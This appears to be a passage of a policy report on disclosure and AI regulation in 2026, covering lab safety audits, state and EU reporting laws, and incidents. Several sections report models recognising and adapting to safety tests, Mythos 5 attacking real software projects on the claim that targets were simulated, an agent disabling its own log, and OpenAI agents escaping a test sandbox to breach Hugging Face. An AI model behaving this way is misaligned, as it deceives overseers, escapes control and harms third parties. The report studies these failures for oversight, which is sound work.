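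A group of leading medical journals announced that from September 2005 they would refuse to publish clinical trials that had not been publicly registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714. This threat from private editors worked because researchers badly wanted to publish. AI labs don't have the same need to publish in journals, so a similar threat would have to come from someone whose approval they do need, such as a regulator or a large customer.

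Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large publicly funded trials of heart disease treatments published before and after 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Only two of the 25 later trials did, after researchers were required to register that measure in advance. This suggests that registration curbed selective reporting, but the sample was only 55 trials. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over the period, which would make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

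A legal duty to report clinical trial results has worked less well. Congress imposed one in 2007, and regulations later clarified which trials it covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent within the one-year deadline and 64 per cent overall. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed any. But the register did show which results were missing, so outsiders could count them.

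### When consumers read the evidence

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) is a well-known field study of disclosure to consumers. It examines salad dressings sold in American supermarkets before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. This fits the pattern unravelling predicts, but the process stopped early. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not tell which had the most. Once labels were required, the fattiest dressings lost significant market share.

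Conditions for unravelling were unusually good in the salad dressing market. Makers could measure fat cheaply, everyone knew that they could, and false labels were illegal. Yet the new labels drove shoppers away from the fattiest dressings, which would not have happened if shoppers had already treated a missing label as a sign of the highest possible fat content. A specialist regulator ought to be more suspicious than a shopper, so the study can't show how far officials would be misled. But AI evidence is much more complicated than fat content, and regulators have less practice at reading it.

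Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Scores also rose in cities where restaurants could choose whether to show the card. This is one of the better results for voluntary disclosure, probably because the county's inspectors supplied the evidence. Customers knew that every restaurant had a grade, so a restaurant that didn't show its card could not plausibly claim to have no grade.

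Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed this in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. With more years of data, they traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in the region before the cards arrived, and found no evidence that grading had made people healthier. So better scores may partly reflect restaurants learning to satisfy inspectors, or inspectors rounding scores up to the next grade.

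In both markets, sellers with good evidence gained customers by showing it. These studies are therefore relevant to whether a lab would prove that its model was safe, but hardly relevant to whether it would reveal how much regulation it could afford.

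## Audits of what AI labs publish by choice

Since 2023, outside researchers have been scoring AI companies on what the companies choose to publish. These audits are the closest thing to a systematic record of voluntary disclosure in AI. Most measure what a company tells the public, which may be less than it tells a regulator in confidence.

### Nine companies, none above C+

The newest audit, from July, is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. In the results table, "existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced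 AI.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
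| Mistral | – | F | F | D- | F |

Every company did at least as well on sharing information as on assessing risk. A company can publish a lot about its policies without having tested its models thoroughly. xAI's evaluations, for instance, included no data on whether its models could do AI research, and the institute found no procedure linking xAI's risk thresholds to its deployment decisions.

Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four got lower grades and only Meta improved. The longer trend is better for the leaders. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic came top with a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, as IEEE Spectrum reported. Grades from different editions are only roughly comparable, but those for existential safety have stayed low throughout. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) described a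 row of Ds and Fs in that category, and the best grade there in 2026 was still a D+.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Companies can revise pledges like these without penalty, although they at least made these changes publicly.

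The grades are only a rough guide to disclosure, because the reviewers also considered conduct, such as military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify how safely a model performs.

### One hundred questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more directly by scoring 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data or reports the results of risk tests. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their draft scores.

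The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, earning 15 per cent of the available points for describing its properties. They earned 25 per cent on how people use their models and 26 per cent on computing power. They did much better, at 69 per cent, on their rules for using a model, which a company has to state anyway if it wants to enforce them.

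The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025, though much of the fall may come from a harder test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. The list of companies scored also changed. Some of the fall did reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

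### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. These commitments were a forerunner of the accord of September 2026. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators. They gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

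The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible because, by the paper's own scores, only five companies earned any points and none earned more than two out of three. The strongest area was the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

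Wang and colleagues had trouble deciding what some promises meant. The two researchers who scored the companies agreed on only 76 per cent of the points, partly because it is unclear what counts as "advancing privacy". They also stress that a missing document does not prove a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publicly disclosing that it had.

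A company's rank depends heavily on which questions the auditors ask. IBM got nearly full marks from Wan and colleagues but scored 53 per cent in this audit. OpenAI was in the middle of one list and at the top of the other.

### What a score leaves out

All these audits count only published items, so they can't count findings that labs withhold. An index would probably give the same score to a lab that ran three tests and published them all as to one that ran 30 and published the best three. The second lab might look more thorough if its three results covered more topics.

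A low score can also be misleading. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for six companies, it found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company. Some of what looks to a regulator like nondisclosure may therefore be information that a company published where it is hard to find.

The lab may also have failed to find the evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for incidents in its cybersecurity tests missed one, which the company found only while gathering transcripts for METR.

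### Whether the pattern fits the theory

The companies' scores range from 14 to 95, whereas if unravelling worked on them, nearly all would publish nearly everything. Wan and colleagues suspect that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. This would explain why five of them scored in the middle. It also resembles the approval example of Shishkin and colleagues, where a lab that has proved enough to get approved has no reason to prove more.

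It is harder to tell whether labs with good results disclose more. In the Future of Life Institute's table, the three labs with the best grades for risk assessment also have the best grades for information sharing. But the reviewers judged both mainly from what the companies had told them or the public, so a lab that tested carefully but did not disclose it would look like one that had not tested. Turner and colleagues could compare journal articles on antidepressants with the FDA's files, but nobody has comparable files for AI labs.

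IBM may disclose more because it has less to hide. It told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million in total, which is very little for this industry, and a small model probably has few dangerous abilities to report. But the three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do.

Companies tend to disclose less when the results might be bad. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results. All 16 White House signatories reported capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing had covered every risk they had promised to examine. Wan and colleagues explain that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could invite lawsuits.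 This pattern is consistent with concealment, but it is equally consistent with Dye's model, since some of these companies may never have run the tests.

The largest gaps, though, are in training data and computing power. Companies say least about training data, over which several of them face copyright suits, and the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power reveal the least about it. Disclosure on either subject can hurt a company, whether or not the facts reveal any danger.

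Capability tests don't fit neatly into the theory, because the same result can be good news for one reader and bad news for another. Customers may see a high score on a hacking test as a sign that the model is strong, while a regulator may see it as a sign that the model is dangerous. A lab may publish the score to attract customers and accept the risk of stricter rules. The regulator then gets useful evidence as a by-product of marketing, but it can't expect labs to publish evidence of a risk that no customer finds attractive, such as a tendency to deceive.

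The audits offer only hints about whether labs face consequences for not disclosing. Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the 2025 index and received no score. Six others, including Anthropic and xAI, submitted no report either, but Wan and colleagues scored them anyway because of their importance. A company considered less important could therefore avoid a low score by declining. The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 to seven in a year, which suggests that companies did not expect serious consequences for staying silent. None of the audits checked whether low scorers lost customers or faced tougher rules.

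Public questions have some effect on what companies disclose. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after the companies saw their draft scores and responded. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. As in the experiment by Farina and Leccese, companies seem more willing to provide missing information when they think someone will notice that it is missing.

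### Reasons to withhold

Labs have good reasons to withhold some evidence. For example, a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But the audits suggest that labs could disclose more than they do. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of their indicators on weight security, and Wan and colleagues believe that a company can meet theirs with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both met Wan and colleagues' indicators, though they cite security concerns on other questions.

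Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason for labs to withhold information. Investors have put enormous sums into computing power, and a lab that revealed how it used its share would help its rivals. IBM is more open, but it isn't competing at the frontier, so it gives away less. The risk of misuse is the best reason to withhold the details of some tests, such as those on biological weapons, but it is a poor reason to withhold the overall result or the fact that a test took place.

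Other reasons for not publishing are weaker. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report, and another said that this kind of transparency did not suit a firm that sells to businesses. Fear of lawsuits may well matter more than either, but it is an argument for a reporting law, because the evidence most likely to interest a court is also what a regulator needs.

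Security, secrecy and misuse are much weaker arguments against showing evidence to a regulator in confidence than against publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, while their public reporting on the effects of their models progresses unevenly. Its two researchers read more than 150 documents from or about 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). If the finding about private sharing is right, public scores understate what some officials know. The practice is fairly new. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with an arrangement to give the US government non-public information about their models.

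### Whether anyone can check

Little of what labs publish is verifiable in the economists' sense. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company had released the code and the prompts. AI21 Labs and IBM did this for capability tests, only IBM did it for risk tests, and no company did it for safeguard tests. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

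The published figures may still be honest, but readers have to take the lab's word for them. Neither the theorem of Ali and colleagues nor the older unravelling result gives any assurance about evidence that readers can't check.

Publishing the prompts used to test for dangerous capabilities would be unwise, so an outside evaluator is the natural substitute. Singer and colleagues likewise favour letting companies design their own safety practices as long as public bodies can verify the results. How much an evaluator adds depends on what the lab lets it see. When METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too few, or too easy, to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this view.

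In November, METR published a similar evaluation of Mythos 5.2. METR concluded that the model was a substantial advance, based mainly on one task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR received no payment and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR disclosed all of this, and it based a separate assessment of Anthropic on much more internal information. A regulator that read only the summary in the system card would still be relying on Anthropic for part of the evidence and, to some extent, for the wording.

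### Models that suspect a test

Even when the lab is honest and the evaluator is independent, a test can mislead if the model realises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The technical report behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

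A model that considers whether it is in a test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing and 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations, the evaluators will see it misbehave in

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

of cases. If it suspects a test only a tenth of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave there in 18 per cent of cases, nearly seven times as often. But if suspicion makes no difference to the model, the evaluators' figure is exactly right. The 96 per cent alone can't settle which of these is closer to the truth, and the evaluators have few unsuspecting cases to compare, only 40 in every 1,000.

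In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that the card omits how the choices changed, and by how much. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or it might have taken a risk it would have avoided with real people.

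The labs acknowledge that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise tests, and unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away. AISI named the same limitation of its own testing in April, so the weakness affects evidence from a government laboratory as much as evidence from a company.

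An audit can also leave a lab and a government with different readings of the same results. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A regulator setting terms for the newer models would want to know which, because only better training would be a reason for lighter terms.

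When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is much less informative than its bad behaviour, because a safe model and a cautious but dangerous one would both behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real.

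Evaluation awareness therefore gives the regulator most reason to doubt clean results, which are the ones a lab that wants lenient terms will volunteer. A law that required reporting would also reveal failures, which are stronger evidence, but it could not make the clean results more convincing.

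## What labs must report by law and what they have only promised

Some of the documents that auditors graded in 2026 were no longer voluntary. Since January, California has required the largest labs to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk tests. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed reporting laws too.

These laws require labs to report evidence about how dangerous a model is. None of the three state laws makes a lab reveal how long a delay it could withstand or what stricter safeguards would cost. Evidence about how much regulation a lab can bear therefore remains voluntary, and this is the kind that best fits the theorem of Ali and colleagues.

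### Who has to report

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy these thresholds and much of California's wording.

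In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, and must show that it complies by other means. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the American one, but the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

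| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (frameworks and audits January 2028) | August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
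| Required outside check | None | None | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model (under the Code) |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European maximum fine, which rises with a company's revenue. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. If hiding a piece of evidence saved a lab $4 million, the lab would still be $3 million better off after paying the California fine. Bad publicity may deter labs more than state fines do.

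The three state laws also require smaller frontier labs to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting them apply only to large labs. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, have a serious incident and pay no such fine for failing to report it.

### Publishing a policy

The state laws require each large lab to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's law goes slightly further by requiring labs to describe in detail how they handle each subject.

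Because the framework is binding, labs have a reason to promise little. A lab that promises 20 tests for every model and runs 19 has broken the law, even though it knows much more about its model than a lab that complies by promising five and running five.

A lab can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, it could lawfully drop a pledge to pause development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that SB 53 allows a lab to publish a framework under which it would do almost nothing about these risks.

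Such a framework would at least be public. The ten fixed subjects also make gaps easier to notice, which may encourage labs to fill them, as in Farina and Leccese's experiment.

Labs that have signed the European Code give their framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Private reporting suits evidence that would help rivals or thieves, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

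### Reporting test results

The state laws require a transparency report from a large lab when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The lab must summarise the results, good or bad, of every assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework.

However, the lab decides which assessments its framework calls for, and the transparency report doesn't have to mention any extra tests the lab chooses to run. The state laws thus resemble the mandatory rule in the earlier testing example, under which labs had to report whatever they found but didn't have to test. Such a rule limits selective reporting of the promised tests, but it can also discourage labs from promising difficult ones.

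The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. They cover only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's or user's control. A model that only makes a human hacker far more effective seems to fall outside this definition. The European Code covers offensive cyber capabilities more generally, as well as harmful manipulation. The difference may matter little for now, because labs often publish hacking results to impress customers.

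The state laws forbid labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This brings the evidence closer to what economists call verifiable, because a lab that invents a result risks a fine. The laws don't specify whether omitting a bad result from an extra test would make a report misleading. If courts decided it would, the ban could cover much of the evidence that the reporting duty doesn't.

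A lab can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, which leaves the state no time to react. The European Code requires the lab to send the AI Office a report before the model enters the market, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The Code also recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

Labs may use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. The state laws require labs to submit a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The wording is broader than for released models because it isn't limited to assessments under the framework, but a lab that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. In California a lab can set another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois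 the agency has to agree to it.

### Reporting incidents

The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. If a frontier model's weights were stolen, the lab would therefore have nothing to report under these three headings until someone was hurt. The European Code gives a lab five days to report the theft itself.

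The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Suppose a lab finds that one of its AI agents has switched off its own activity log. The lab has to report this only if the agent used deception, the episode was not part of a test designed to provoke it, and the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The lab judges this first, and if it decides the episode doesn't qualify, the state may never hear about it.

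The deadlines for reporting an incident differ in both length and starting point. California gives a lab 15 days from when it discovers the incident, so a lab could argue that it had discovered nothing until its internal review was over. New York and Illinois give a lab 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving its review unfinished. In all three states, a lab that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

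A state report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the European Code, a lab also has to analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A regulator that wants to write better rules would learn much more from the European report because it explains why the safeguards failed.

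### Redactions, audits and employees

Labs may redact the documents they publish under the state laws when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A redaction is easier to notice than a test the lab never mentioned, but a regulator who sees only the published version can't tell whether the missing passage contains instructions for a weapon or just an embarrassing result. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act includes a general duty to show the state the original.

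From 2028, Illinois will require large labs to show unredacted documents to an independent auditor. The auditor will check compliance and assess the lab's internal controls. The lab may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. The lab will then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

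Such an audit should catch a lab that ran a test required by its framework and left out the result. It can't make a weak framework stronger, and it may give labs another reason to keep their promises few and vague. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again may still be reluctant to criticise the lab.

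California and Illinois law also forbids labs from retaliating against employees responsible for handling safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. This provides another check on labs because employees know which tests exist, while a regulator usually doesn't. A lab that hides a result has to consider that someone who saw it might report it. California dropped contractors from these protections before its bill passed, though they may also see test results.

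### From reports to new rules

In most of the theory, the same regulator reads the evidence and sets the rules. California largely separates these roles. The Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports and the summaries about internal use, but the legislature writes the law. Each year the office will give legislators anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. It may also forward individual incident reports, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

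This separation gives a lab less reason to fear that reporting candidly will lead to stricter terms for itself. But it can also leave legislators with too little detail to write good rules. Anonymity may not protect labs much, since there are so few that an informed reader could often guess which one reported an incident.

New York's system is closer to the theory because the office that reads the reports can also write rules to implement the law, and may require labs to report or publish more information. This power doesn't let it impose whatever burden it chooses on a lab. Still, if one lab reveals an unfamiliar kind of failure, the office might ask every lab for more information. The governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

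In Europe, labs that decline to sign the Code may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, according to official guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The guidelines give the reason that the AI Office will understand less about how these labs comply. In contrast, the companies that ignored the EPA's request for data on nanomaterials faced no such consequence.

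### The September accord

The White House accord of September 2026 asks for some of the same things without the force of law. It contained four commitments but no dates. In December the administration announced deadlines for the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

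- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies would hire auditors a year before Illinois requires them to. That may not produce evidence any sooner, because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or give them to the government. The companies also set their own internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company met an easy one.

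A company would gain the advantage of promising before the results are known only if it committed to releasing the findings whatever they were. If an auditor found a serious weakness in February, the dated commitments would let the company keep it private, although a state law might still require a report.

### Light duties or outside checks

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a similar rationale for SB 53, which is that starting with structured transparency lets California collect evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

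Industry groups wanted even lighter duties. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies may also face an emerging patchwork of state rules, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes. For now, the three laws overlap so much that one set of documents could satisfy most of their requirements. Each also lets a lab meet its incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one.

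Opponents of SB 53 succeeded in weakening its checks. The bill once required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September 2025, legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

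New York also scaled back its law before finalizing it. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also listed requirements for an annual independent audit and for making unredacted safety protocols available to the state. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It drops both requirements and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

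Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which includes audits. Unravelling would predict this of labs with good procedures, since an auditor can confirm their claims and expose rivals who can't match them. But the Illinois audits cover only compliance, so a lab could support them without much fear of what they would reveal about its models.

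Advocates of verification disagree about how much of it SB 53 already provides. Singer and colleagues say the law's approach empowers public bodies to verify labs' claims, but they add that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text fits the second description better, because the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no inspectors and no right to search a lab's test records.

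The group also objects that SB 53 doesn't require a lab to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found and reported, and gives the state no emergency powers to deal with one. These are arguments against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, which would be much harder to update than a state law.

The case for light duties is strongest against rules that prescribe particular tests, because a test that is useful this year may be worthless next year. The case is weaker against inspecting records. An auditor doesn't need to know the ideal test to find out which tests a lab ran, how often it repeated them and which results it left out. A law could let labs choose their tests and still require a register of them.

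### Compliance so far

Outsiders can check whether labs comply with part of California's law, because frameworks and transparency reports are public. Since January, for example, large labs' frameworks have had to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI's risk thresholds weren't linked to its deployment decisions, but this doesn't establish a violation, since the law sets no standard for the description and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

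Incident reports are harder to track because California exempts them from its public records law, along with the summaries about internal use and the reports from employees. The annual summaries of incidents and of employees' reports begin in January 2027. Even then, a low number of reported incidents could mean that labs had few accidents, that their accidents didn't meet the definition, or that they failed to report them. Without access to the labs' own records, the state can't easily tell which explanation is right.

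Spangler reported the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office in September, a little over three months before the state's law was due to take effect. In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large labs had until 1 January to register. New York's first public summary of incidents is due in 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

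## Incidents and rule negotiations in 2026

The reporting laws played little part in revealing the best-known AI incidents of 2026. Governments and the public learned of them from victims, outside researchers, or labs that disclosed them voluntarily.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate, they connected the company's agents to the attack the next day, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

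An internal OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI disclosed this itself in August.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, differs on one part of the story, saying that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. If so, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, though it had at least a day in which it could have tried to if its own staff made the connection first. On either account, the public already knew about the breach when OpenAI disclosed who had caused it.

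Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and no reason to protect OpenAI. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that a second party with opposed interests can reveal what the first might hide.

### Whether any law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether the breach had to be reported. Only California's law was in force in July. Because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could apply.

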